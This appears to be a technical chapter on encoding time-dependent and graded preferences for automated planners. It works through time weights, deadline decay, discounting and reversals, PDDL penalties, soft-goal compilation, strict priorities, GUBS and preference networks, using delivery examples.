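Suppose that preferences about deliveries at different times are additively independent. The utility of an outcome $c$ is then a weighted sum over the time points from the deadline $d$ to the horizon $h$:

$$U_G(c) = \sum_{i=d}^{h} k_i\,u(a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount that arrives at time $i$, $u$ gives the value of that amount, and $k_i$ is the weight of time $i$. Using the same $u$ for every time assumes that people's preferences about amounts don't change during the day.

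The weights can follow any pattern. Haddawy and Hanks describe a warehouse where deliveries are equally valuable at any time from 8 a.m. to noon, then become less and less valuable until midnight. Steady deliveries all morning are worth as much as equally steady deliveries for the rest of the day, so the weights for each period add up to 1/2. With one time point per hour, the five morning points get 1/10 each, and the twelve later points get 12/156, 11/156 and so on down to 1/156.

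Their longest example goes down to the minute. A planner has to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse, with a deadline 240 minutes from now and a horizon at 280 minutes. They divide the time between into 40 one-minute points. The person's answers to lottery questions give the first minute a weight of 2/41, and a line through the answers for other minutes gives

$$k_i = \frac{2}{41} - \frac{i-1}{820} = \frac{41-i}{820}$$

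The weights therefore fall evenly from 40/820 in the first minute to 1/820 in the last, and they add up to 1.

The person's answers about lotteries also give the value of an amount. The person finds two tons for certain as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing, and one ton as good as an even chance of two tons or nothing. These answers fit a straight line. Haddawy and Hanks set the value of 0.1 tons at 1, because four tons spread evenly over 40 minutes is 0.1 tons a minute. Each ton is then worth 10, so the value of $x$ tons is $u(x) = 10x$.

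They use this function to compare two plans that each deliver two tons in total. Plan 1 has a 0.5 chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes and a 0.5 chance of delivering both tons in the first. Plan 2 has a 0.6 chance of delivering both tons in the second minute and a 0.4 chance of delivering both in the first.

| Outcome | Calculation | Utility | Chance under Plan 1 | Chance under Plan 2 |
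|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tons in minute 1 | $20 \times 40/820$ | 40/41 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One ton in each minute | $10 \times 40/820 + 10 \times 39/820$ | 39.5/41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both tons in minute 2 | $20 \times 39/820$ | 39/41 | 0 | 0.6 |

The expected utilities are

$$EU(1) = \frac{0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 39.5}{41} = \frac{39.75}{41} \qquad EU(2) = \frac{0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 39}{41} = \frac{39.4}{41}$$

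so Plan 1 is better. The plans deliver the same amount, so the whole difference comes from lateness. Delaying one ton by one minute costs 10/820. On average, half a ton arrives a minute late under Plan 1 and 1.2 tons do under Plan 2. The difference of 0.7 tons costs 7/820, which is the gap of 0.35/41 between the two plans.

The scale can mislead because a utility of 1 is not the maximum. It stands for delivering 0.1 tons in every minute, whereas delivering all four tons in the first minute scores $40 \times 40/820$, or about 1.95. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so this is harmless as long as the planner compares only deliveries, but it matters once other attributes enter the sum. Haddawy and Hanks add a fuel score that runs from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.02. With that weight, the entire difference between the best and worst fuel use counts only as much as delaying one ton by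 about 1.6 minutes. A designer who read the 0.02 as "fuel is two per cent of what matters" would misunderstand how the planner trades fuel against delivery time.

### When enough has arrived

The sum gives a delivery at 7 p.m. the same value whatever came before it, but the warehouse has no use for more than 100 tons. If ten tons arrive every hour from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., the total reaches 100 tons, yet the hourly weights above still add value for ten more at 7 p.m., so the planner keeps the trucks running until midnight.

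Counting only the tons that keep the total within the target, as Haddawy and Hanks suggest, means replacing the amount delivered, $A_i$, with

$$B_i = \min\Bigl\{A_i,\; 100 - \sum_{j<i} B_j\Bigr\}$$

At 7 p.m. the earlier $B_j$ already add up to 100, so the delivery adds no value, and the weighted sum works again with $B_i$ in place of $A_i$. The value of a delivery now depends on a running total that the planner has to store, which causes difficulties for objectives that reward a planner step by step.

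The change also affects the questions a designer can ask. With 17 hourly points, ten counted tons at every point would total 170, which the new definition rules out. People may answer badly when a lottery contains an impossible outcome, so Haddawy and Hanks use five tons at every point instead, a total of 85. Five tons then has a value of 1 and ten tons a value of more than 1, which is acceptable. The four-ton example already avoids an impossible outcome, since 0.1 tons in each of 40 minutes totals exactly four.

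The formula gives credit in order of arrival. That suits a warehouse that prefers early deliveries, but not one that wants fresh tomatoes for an evening market and so has weights that rise during the day. A hundred tons delivered in the morning would meet the target at a low weight, and the evening delivery would get no credit. The planner would score higher by cancelling the morning delivery, even if the warehouse could give those tomatoes away.

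### Single events and lasting conditions

Some goals can be met only once. A plan can deliver a single parcel at 9 a.m. or at 10 a.m. but not both, so it makes no sense to ask about a delivery at every time point. Haddawy and Hanks recommend valuing such outcomes directly. Each possible delivery time gives one outcome, so the designer can assign a value to delivery at 9, another to delivery at 10, and so on, without summing over time.

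Other conditions can become true, stop being true and become true again. Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, assumes that each goal is achieved once, and notes that a designer can add an artificial goal that becomes true at the first or last achievement. If a truck reaches the depot at 11 a.m., leaves, and returns at 2 p.m., the first arrival matters to someone who needed to unload it, while the last matters to someone who wants it there for the evening.

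A lasting condition can also earn credit at every time point at which it holds. This combines easily with graded values, such as the 0, 0.7 and 1 for having block B on nothing, on a block of the wrong colour and on a red block. The time weights then apply to whichever value holds at that point. Suppose there are three checks, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Plan | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Total |
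|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put B on a blue block and leave it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Wait for a red block | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Use the blue block first, then the red | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

With a plain goal of "B on a red block at the end", the second and third plans would be equally good and the first would fail. With graded values, a plan scores higher if it reaches a partial result quickly and improves it later.

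This structure also lets a planner reject a plan before finishing it. Haddawy and Hanks derive a condition for this by comparing the least that one unfinished plan can achieve with the most that another can. Suppose the first plan has probability $\alpha$ of reaching at least a half-satisfied state, with utility 0.5, by the deadline and keeping it. Its expected utility is then at least $0.5\alpha$. The second plan has a 0.9 chance of achieving nothing until only a tenth of the total time weight is left. At best, it succeeds fully for that last tenth in those cases and throughout in the other 0.1 of cases, so its expected utility can't exceed $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 0.38, the planner can drop the second plan without finishing either one.

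For maintenance goals, the designer divides the interval into stretches during which the relevant quantity doesn't change, and adds up their values:

$$U_G(c) = \sum_k u(a_k, d_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the level during stretch $k$ and $d_k$ is how long the stretch lasts. A warehouse that is too warm for one hour out of eight can then earn partial credit. If $u$ is proportional to duration, four breaks of 15 minutes are as bad as one break of an hour. That may be right for the comfort of the staff. It is wrong for a vaccine that a single freezing ruins, because good conditions later in the day can't make up for the damage. The designer can repair this much as with the 100 tons, by tracking whether the vaccine is still usable instead of its temperature.

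### How value falls after a deadline

PYRRHUS, the planner presented in *Utility-Directed Planning*, handles lateness more simply. Each goal has a coefficient for how much it is worth and a decay function, which equals 1 until the time the goal is due and falls after that. A delivery with a coefficient of 10 and a decay value of 0.8 at 12:30 is worth 8 at that time. Being half an hour late reduces the value by 2, so the late plan is better only if it saves resources worth more than that.

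The decay function also helps the search. PYRRHUS works out the earliest time at which an unfinished plan could still meet each goal, and the value at that time is the most the goal can contribute. If the plan's best possible total is below the value of a plan already found, the planner drops it. Haddawy and Hanks report that, in tests on 13 cargo problems, when the deadline was too early for any plan to meet, finding the best plan was much easier than finding any plan that met the plain goal. When the deadline was late, finding the best plan was consistently harder. This is probably because every delay past an early deadline lowers a plan's value, which makes weak plans easy to spot, while many plans can meet a late deadline equally well.

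The right shape for the decay depends on what happens to a late result. Benton, Coles and Coles (2012), in *Temporal Planning with Preferences and Time-Dependent Continuous Costs*, compare reaching a terminal after the ferry has left, where a minute is as bad as an hour, with delivering goods to a shop one second late, which hardly matters. Their planner, OPTIC, handles both cases. For gradual lateness, Benton gives the cost of achieving a goal at time $t$ as

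$$c(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le t_d \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - t_d}{t_f - t_d}\,C & t_d < t \le t_f \\[6pt] C & t > t_f \end{cases}$$

where $t_d$ is the deadline, $t_f$ is the time at which the full cost falls due, and $C$ is that full cost. If linen is due at noon and the full cost of 6 applies from 1 p.m., a delivery at 12:20 costs 2.

The penalty stops rising at 1 p.m., so once the linen is an hour late, delivering it sooner does not improve a plan's score. If the penalty for not delivering is also 6, a plan that delivers the linen after 1 p.m. scores no better than one that never delivers it. A designer who still wants the linen by the evening must let the penalty keep rising or increase the penalty for non-delivery.

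The bend at the deadline also affects plans with uncertain travel times. A van with an even chance of arriving at 11:50 or 12:10 arrives at noon on average, but its expected lateness penalty is 0.5, because arriving early does not offset arriving late. If the van leaves ten minutes sooner, it arrives by noon in either case and the penalty is zero.

A series of all-or-nothing deadlines can approximate the slope. For example, the linen could incur a penalty of 2 for each of the deadlines at 12:00, 12:20 and 12:40 that it misses. Arriving 21 or 39 minutes late would then incur a penalty of 4, whereas the penalties on the slope are 2.1 and 3.9. Benton found that in some problems these steps led to better plans than the exact slope, because they let the planner discard more of the search space. A search that began with coarse steps and refined them did best overall.

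Benton and colleagues also use a fruit delivery to show why the fastest plan need not be the best. A truck carries three fruits to three places: apples, which keep for 20 days, blueberries, which keep for 10, and oranges, which keep for 15. The quickest route takes 15 days and delivers the apples first. A slower one takes 17 days and delivers them last.

| Route | Apples: days on shelf | Blueberries | Oranges | Total |
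|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, blueberries, oranges | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Blueberries, oranges, apples | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

Benton and colleagues prefer the slower route and give its total shelf time as 15 days, but their figures add up to 13, the same as for the quick route, so the total can't explain their preference. The slower route seems better because it gets all three fruits to their shops fit to sell. To express this, the designer has to make the first days on a shelf worth more than later ones. For instance, counting at most five days for each fruit gives the quick route 5 days and the slower route 12.

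### When planning uses up the time

The planners described so far can take as long as they like to choose a plan. In many tasks, the world keeps changing while the planner works, and the planner may find a better plan too late to start it. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off between plan quality and planning time. Each candidate plan has a latest start time, and the planner has to decide which candidate to work on.

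In their example, the planner has time to develop only one of two candidates. Ten time units of work on the safe candidate will certainly produce a plan with a cost of 15. The same work on the risky one has an even chance of producing a plan with a cost of 5 and otherwise produces nothing. Having no plan has a cost of 100. The expected cost is therefore 15 for the safe candidate and $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 100 = 52.5$ for the risky one, so the planner should work on the safe one.

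Now suppose that the planner already has a plan that costs 20 and can still start after the ten units have passed. The safe candidate still leads to a cost of 15, but the risky one now has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 20 = 12.5$, so it becomes the better choice. It is better whenever the existing plan costs less than 25. The best and worst outcomes are the same as before, and the choice depends on the cost of the existing plan, which lies between them.

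Coles and colleagues built a planner on this principle and compared it with one that simply keeps searching after it finds its first plan. They report six problems on which the results differed. Their planner left fewer goals unmet in five and more in one. This is encouraging, but they list only some of the problems, so the results do not show how often the method helps.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let a planner learn how long to search before acting. In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small neural network chooses at each decision whether to act at once or search for up to four frames. During the search, the player makes quick moves without planning while the ghosts or falling blocks keep moving. In speed versions of Hex and Go, the board stays the same during the search, but the player's clock runs down. Choosing the search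 time at each decision beat every fixed search time in all five games.

These game players had no separate penalty for thinking time. Delay hurt them only through its effects in the game, such as a ghost coming closer. Any ranking that covers outcomes in full, including when things happen, should likewise need no such penalty. If late linen already loses value, penalizing planning time as well counts the same delay twice, unless the computing itself costs money.

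Designers also need to know how much a longer search is worth after accounting for the deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows how easily this can be miscalculated when a language model makes decisions for an automated laboratory. If an answer is late, the system carries out a safe fallback action, such as rejecting the sample. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average gain of an answer over the fallback can overestimate the benefit, because the late answers may be the most useful ones. Suppose half of the answers are on time and the average gain is 0.2, so the product is 0.1. If the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most, the on-time answers might gain 0.05 and the late ones 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the laboratory receives only $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$.

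Barazandeh and colleagues found this pattern in 1,200 simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers in reasoning mode would have gained about 0.25 on average, while its on-time answers gained about 0.05. Multiplying the averages predicted about twice the value that the reasoning mode delivered. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, they again found that the calculation overstated the advantage of reasoning over quick answers. The decisions were artificial, and with a stronger model, whose quick answers were already good, the researchers detected neither a gain from reasoning nor an effect of the deadline.

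### Discounting and changes of mind

Discounting gives every result less weight the further it lies in the future, whereas a decay function applies only to a particular goal. Under *exponential* discounting, a result $t$ days away has weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, its weight is $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how fast the weight falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioral research suggesting that the hyperbolic formula describes people better.

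The two formulas behave differently as time passes. Suppose a planner can receive a value of 10 on a given day or 15 a day later. The table compares hyperbolic discounting, where $k = 1$ and a value $V$ therefore counts as $V/(1+\text{delay})$, and exponential discounting, where $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Seen from | Hyperbolic: 10 | Hyperbolic: 15 a day later | Exponential: 10 | Exponential: 15 a day later |
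|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 0.91 | 1.25 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| One day before | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12.15 |
| The day itself | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

Under hyperbolic discounting, the planner prefers the 15 until one day before the 10 becomes available, then switches to the 10. Under exponential discounting, it prefers the 15 throughout, although with $\gamma = 0.5$ it would always prefer the 10.

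The preference reverses because the ratio between the weights of neighbouring days changes with distance. Waiting one more day for 15 instead of 10 is worthwhile if the later day has more than two thirds of the weight of the earlier one. Under the hyperbolic formula, tomorrow has half the weight of today, but a day eleven days away has 11/12 of the weight of one ten days away. Any such change in the ratio produces a reversal for some pair of rewards, so only exponential discounting, which keeps the ratio constant, avoids reversals.

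A reversal does little harm to a planner that makes one plan and carries it out. A planner that replans at every step, as many do to respond to new information, can take the first steps of a plan, which have negative reward, and then abandon it before reaching the benefit. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits take one step each and have rewards of −1, −16 and 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the current step and the two after it, the full plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start, so the planner buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so it goes home. It ends up with −1, which is worse than either exercising or never joining.

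Other ways of favoring the present have similar effects. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) describes a planner that counts the cost of its next step in full and multiplies all later costs by a factor $\beta$ below 1. Suppose that delivering a parcel costs 10, each day of delay costs 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Delivering today costs 10, but waiting a day appears to cost $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, so the planner waits. The comparison is the same the next day, so the planner incurs a cost of 1 each day while always planning to deliver the parcel the day after. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) uses a similar example of a package that should be sent at once.

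A planner that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can also put off collecting a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on until the planner collects it. A planner that looks only two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 after one wait, and waits. It then compares 2/3 now with 3/4 after one wait, and waits again, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the reward at 0.5 now, 0.6 after one wait, 0.608 after two and 0.583 after three, so it waits twice and then collects. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead but rarely have this problem, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

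Weights attached to fixed dates or clock times avoid reversals whatever their shape. Exponential discounting is necessary only if weights depend on the distance from the present. Lattimore and Hutter prove that plans stay consistent if the weights a planner uses later are the original weights for the remaining times, or a constant multiple of them. The tomato weights meet this condition because a delivery at minute 250 has the same weight whether the planner considers it at the start or at minute 200. Even a hyperbolic decay function avoids reversals if it starts from a fixed deadline.

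The designer must still make sure that the times are fixed. A specification such as "240 minutes from now" works if the planner converts it to a clock time once. If the planner reinterprets it each time it replans, the deadline will always be 240 minutes away. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that slightly inconsistent weights, for example from rounding, can cause only a small loss.

Exponential discounting lowers a result's value by the same proportion for each step of delay, so it can't represent a warehouse where a result is worth the same at any time until noon but nothing by midnight. The length of a step also matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-minute steps, a result an hour away keeps 55 per cent of its value, but one a day away keeps less than a millionth. One justification for the formula is that the planner has a $1 - \gamma$ chance of ceasing to exist at each step. If the designer's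 model already includes the chance of a breakdown, discounting for it again makes the planner too impatient.

A harder case is when a person's preferences reverse over time. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) distinguishes two ways to plan with such preferences. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee the reversal. It heads for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a donut shop, then stops for donuts when they are close. A *sophisticated* planner predicts the reversal and can take another route, or even pay to remove the temptation.

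Even the sophisticated planner has to be told which preference to serve. As Skalse and Abate point out, "best" no longer has a single meaning once preferences change with time, and it is unclear whether the new gym member should exercise or go home. If someone asks on Monday for a training session on Friday, then wants to skip it when Friday comes, no discount formula determines which request the planner should follow. The designer has to settle that with the person in advance, and the answer may depend on the day they talk.

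## Writing the ranking with soft goals, penalties and priorities

Once the designer and the clinic agree on what matters and when, the designer must write the ranking in a notation that planning software accepts. Each notation makes some preferences easy to state and others impossible. A convenient test is the clinic delivery, in which medicine and linen are both due at noon. Full success is worth 1, no delivery is worth 0, and medicine on time with linen half an hour late is worth 0.95.

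### Penalties

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard input language for planning software that dates from the planning competitions of the late 1990s. Its third version, from 2006, added preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate at a price. With 8 a.m. as minute 0, the clinic delivery could look like this:

```
(:goal (at robot depot))
(:constraints (and
  (preference med-noon   (within 240 (at medicine clinic)))
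  (preference linen-noon (within 240 (at linen clinic)))
  (preference linen-one  (within 300 (at linen clinic)))))
(:metric minimize (+
  (* 80  (is-violated med-noon))
  (* 5   (is-violated linen-noon))
  (* 15  (is-violated linen-one))
  (* 0.1 (fuel-used))))
```

The goal is a hard constraint, so a plan that doesn't end with the robot back at the depot is invalid. The three named preferences are soft goals. Meeting them makes a plan better, but a plan that breaks them is still valid. `is-violated` equals 1 if the plan breaks the preference and 0 if it doesn't, so the last five lines add up the penalties and the cost of fuel. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest total.

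Suppose Plan B delivers the medicine on time and the linen at 12:30, using 20 litres of fuel. Plan D takes a longer but faster road, delivers both on time and uses 90 litres.

| Plan | Medicine by noon | Linen by noon | Linen by 1 p.m. | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The planner picks B. If Plan D needed only 60 litres, its total would be 6 and the planner would pick it instead. The formula makes getting the linen there on time worth 50 litres of fuel, whether or not the designer considered that trade-off.

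The three penalties add up to 100, so dividing a plan's total penalty by 100 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the clinic's values of 1, 0.95 and 0. A penalty formula assigns a value to every combination of met and missed goals, so it also gives 0.2 to a plan that delivers the linen on time but no medicine, although nobody has asked the clinic to value that outcome.

If results are uncertain, the penalties have to be proportional to differences in utility, not just put outcomes in the right order. If a preference is named but mistakenly left out of the cost formula, it has no effect on the choice of plan.

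### Value minus cost

A designer can also give each goal a value for being met. In *net-benefit planning*, the score of a plan $\pi$ is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p\,:\,\pi \text{ achieves } p} u(p) \;-\; c(\pi)$$

With values of 80, 5 and 15 for the three preferences, Plan B scores $95 - 2 = 93$ and Plan D scores $100 - 9 = 91$. Every plan's penalty total and net benefit add to 100, so the two notations rank plans in the same order. Both assume additive independence unless the designer attaches values to combinations of goals.

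If there are no hard goals, doing nothing is a valid plan with a score of 0, so a robot whose trip costs more than 100 stays at the depot. Every partial plan is also valid, so the planner in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) can stop at any moment and return the best plan it has found so far.

Benton and colleagues illustrate net benefit with a truck that carries three packages and could deliver one to each of four places. A planner that first selects all four goals and then looks for a route will fail, because there aren't enough packages. Choosing a sensible subset is also hard, since the cost of reaching a place depends on where the truck has just been. They give the best plan as driving from A to C, then D, then E, which earns 500 and costs 290 plus the cost of the road between D and E. By their own figures, driving from A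 to E and then D is better by 70, because skipping C loses a goal worth 100 but saves 170 in travel.

### Turning soft goals into ordinary goals

*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) proves that a designer can rewrite any net-benefit problem as an ordinary one, in which the planner must reach every goal at the lowest cost. The special planners that researchers had built for such problems were therefore unnecessary.

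For each soft goal $p$, the rewritten problem contains a new ordinary goal, "$p$ is settled". The planner has two ways to settle it:

- The action *collect(p)* costs nothing, but the planner can use it only if $p$ is true.
- The action *forgo(p)* costs $u(p)$, and the planner can use it only if $p$ is false.

A further action, *end*, must come after all the original actions and before any *collect* or *forgo*. Otherwise, a planner could collect the credit for a package at the clinic and then drive off with the package. Each soft goal also starts with an "unsettled" marker, which *collect* and *forgo* both require and remove, so the planner settles each goal exactly once.

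The proof first matches plans for the original problem with plans for the new one. Given any plan $\pi$ for the original problem, adding *end* and then the appropriate *collect* or *forgo* for each soft goal gives a plan $\pi'$ for the new one. Conversely, every plan for the new problem must have this form. Removing the added actions leaves a plan that meets the original hard goals, because nothing after *end* can make an original condition true.

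The proof then compares costs. The added actions cost nothing except for the goals that the plan forgoes, so

$$c(\pi') = c(\pi) + \sum_{p \text{ not achieved}} u(p) = c(\pi) + \sum_{\text{all } p} u(p) - \sum_{p \text{ achieved}} u(p) = -u(\pi) + \sum_{\text{all } p} u(p)$$

The last sum is the same for every plan, so a higher net benefit always means a lower cost, and the best plan for one problem corresponds to the best plan for the other. For the clinic, suppose the planner's model records whether each item arrived in time. Plan B then costs 2 for fuel plus 5 for forgoing punctual linen, and Plan D costs 9 for fuel, the same totals as with penalties.

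Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from the 2008 planning competition, with 30 minutes for each. The first test used 180 problems and required a provably best plan. Gamer, the most successful specialised planner, solved 71 in their original form, while the most successful ordinary planner solved 78 in rewritten form. The second test used 110 problems and accepted plans that might not be optimal. LAMA, an ordinary planner, found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 cases according to their table and 98 according to their text, compared with 34 for the best specialised planner.

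The first comparison is weaker evidence about rewriting than its totals suggest. The specialised version of the planner that gained most handled soft goals crudely, working out a plan for roughly every subset of them, and the two versions also used different search algorithms. Mips-XXL did slightly worse on the rewritten problems, solving 50 instead of 55. Benton and colleagues had earlier found that handling soft goals directly worked better than rewriting them. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to a cost estimate that led the planner to forgo every soft goal, and to a missing refinement that fixes the order in which the planner settles the goals. Without a fixed order, ten soft goals produce more than 3.6 million equivalent endings for each plan.

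These planners are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. It also covers values and penalties for combinations of conditions. For example, the clinic needs only one of the two generators from earlier, so each generator becomes a soft goal worth 0.9, with a penalty of 0.8 for having both. A designer who can write only ordinary goals and action costs can therefore still express graded values, if someone supplies the numbers.

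### Strict priorities

Often nobody wants to supply numerical penalties. It is easier to say that medicine comes first, then linen, then mail, and that no amount of a lower item makes up for a higher one. This is called a *strict* or lexicographic priority, the latter named after alphabetical order, in which a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same.

For three yes-or-no goals, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict priority exactly:

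| Medicine | Linen | Mail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

This works because each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. Weights of 100, 2 and 1 produce the same order. With 20 goals, starting at 1 and doubling the weight for each goal makes the top weight 524,288.

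Under uncertainty, weights and strict priorities can lead to different plans. Suppose the robot can either deliver the linen and mail for certain or try to deliver only the medicine, with some chance of success. With weights of 4 for medicine, 2 for linen and 1 for mail, the planner tries for the medicine if the chance is above 3/4. With weights of 100, 2 and 1, a chance above 0.03 is enough. If the planner instead applies strict priority to the *probability* of each goal, any chance above zero is enough, even one in a million.

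Using cost only as a tie-breaker is also a strict priority, with the chance of success first and cost second. Take two plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.901 | 1,000 |
| Cheap | 0.900 | 10 |

Strict priority selects the thorough plan, which costs 990 more and succeeds one extra time in a thousand. Under a net-benefit formula, this choice would make sense only if success were worth more than $990 / 0.001 = 990{,}000$. If the gain were one in a million, success would have to be worth more than 990 million.

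No assignment of numbers to plans can reproduce this rule for every possible pair of plans. For each probability of success, the numbers would have to leave a gap between a low-cost plan and a high-cost one, and none of these gaps could overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

### Putting the trade-off back

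Freire and Delgado's GUBS criterion adds a bonus $K$ for success to a bounded cost term $u(C)$. With a large enough $K$, every success ranks above every failure, which is usually what designers want from a strict priority. But a small gain in the chance of success does not justify an unlimited increase in cost, as it would under a strict priority.

For example, let $u(C) = e^{-C/1000}$, which falls from 1 towards 0, and let $K = 2$. Assume that each plan costs the same whether or not it succeeds.

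$$\text{Thorough: } e^{-1} + 2 \times 0.901 \approx 2.170 \qquad\qquad \text{Cheap: } e^{-0.01} + 2 \times 0.900 \approx 2.790$$

The cheap plan ranks higher, and the thorough plan would rank higher only if $K$ were above about 622. Someone who thinks an extra one-in-a-thousand chance is worth 990 can choose such a $K$, but has to make that choice explicit.

A designer could also charge a fixed penalty for failure, or discount future costs. Freire and Delgado prove that neither gives the same guarantee. Whatever penalty or discount factor the designer picks, there is some problem in which it leads the planner to accept a lower chance of success to save money. With GUBS this can happen too, but the designer can limit it in advance for all problems. When the plans' chances of success are $P$ and a smaller $P'$, the less reliable plan can win only if

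$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K}{K + R}$$

where $R$ is the range of $u$. For 0.900 and 0.901, this means that the cheap plan can never win if $K$ is 900 times the range or more.

A side effect of the bounded cost function is that the planner becomes careless with money once it has spent a lot. At the start of the plan above, spending another 100 lowers $u$ by 0.095, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 0.048. After the planner has spent 5,000, another 100 lowers $u$ by only 0.0006, so raising the chance of success by about 0.0003 is enough. The planner also has to track its spending, because the best action in a given situation now depends on how much it has already spent.

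Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a simulated river crossing. The traveller can walk to a distant bridge and cross safely, or save time by swimming and risk going over a waterfall. With $K$ equal to the range of $u$, the chance of crossing was above 0.96 in all three strengths of current. But in the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower chance of success than the fixed penalty or discounting did for the same expected cost. A gentler cost function narrowed the difference, so the designer has to choose the shape of $u$ as carefully as $K$.

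### Conditional preference networks

Some notations avoid numbers altogether. A *conditional preference network* collects all-else-equal statements about attributes. Each attribute is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one attribute to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first. Every attribute has a small table of preferences. For the clinic, it might look like this:

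| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | delivered rather than not |
| Linen | none | on time rather than late |
| Van | medicine delivered | refrigerated rather than ordinary |
| Van | medicine not delivered | ordinary rather than refrigerated |

The only arrow runs from medicine to van. To show that one outcome is better than another, a planner looks for a chain of single changes from the worse outcome to the better one, each an improvement according to the tables. Starting from no medicine, late linen and an ordinary van, it can add the medicine, then switch to the refrigerated van, then have the linen arrive on time. Each change is an improvement, so the final outcome is better than the first.

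No such chain connects "medicine delivered, linen late" with "no medicine, linen on time". Getting from the second to the first would mean making the linen late, and getting from the first to the second would mean removing the medicine. Neither change is an improvement under the tables. The network therefore doesn't rank these two outcomes, although this is probably the choice the clinic cares about most. Extended versions of the notation let a designer specify that one attribute matters more than another.

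The tables can also imply more than the designer meant. The chain above passes through medicine in an ordinary van, and so ranks that outcome above no medicine. That ranking is wrong if the heat would spoil the medicine. The designer could make the preference about medicine depend on the van, but the arrows would form a loop. No single change would improve either "medicine in a refrigerated van" or "no medicine in an ordinary van", and the network would not rank one above the other. Replacing the attribute with "usable medicine delivered" is simpler.

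These tables describe finished outcomes. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents a logical language for preferences about how states and actions unfold during a plan. This language also uses no numbers, and the paper includes a planner, PPlan, that uses it.

### Partial orders

A *partial order* ranks some pairs of items and leaves others uncompared. Siler and Cox's *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* uses a partial order over goals to compare plans. Plan A is better than plan B if every goal that only B achieves ranks below some goal that only A achieves.

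Suppose medicine ranks above linen and above mail, but nobody has compared linen with mail. A plan that delivers only medicine beats a plan that delivers both linen and mail. The rule doesn't rank medicine with linen against medicine with mail. It does impose a strict priority, because one important goal outweighs any number of lesser ones. If the designer ranks all the goals from top to bottom, the rule gives exactly the alphabetical kind of order.

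When a plan's results are uncertain, the planner has to compare the chances of different outcomes. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) compares plans by how likely they are, for each outcome, to reach that outcome or a better one. A plan *dominates* another if its chance of doing so is at least as high for every outcome and higher for at least one. A plan that no other plan dominates is *undominated*.

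Of the clinic's three original plans, A and C risk delivering nothing, while Plan B is certain to bring the linen late.

| Plan | Chance of full success | Chance of late linen or better |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Plan C dominates A. Neither B nor C dominates the other, even though everyone agrees on the order of the outcomes. The choice between them again depends on how close late linen comes to full success.

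### Indifference and incomparability

A person who doesn't rank either of two outcomes above the other may be *indifferent*, meaning that each outcome is at least as good as the other, or may find them *incomparable*, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. A utility function can't express incomparability because it assigns each outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

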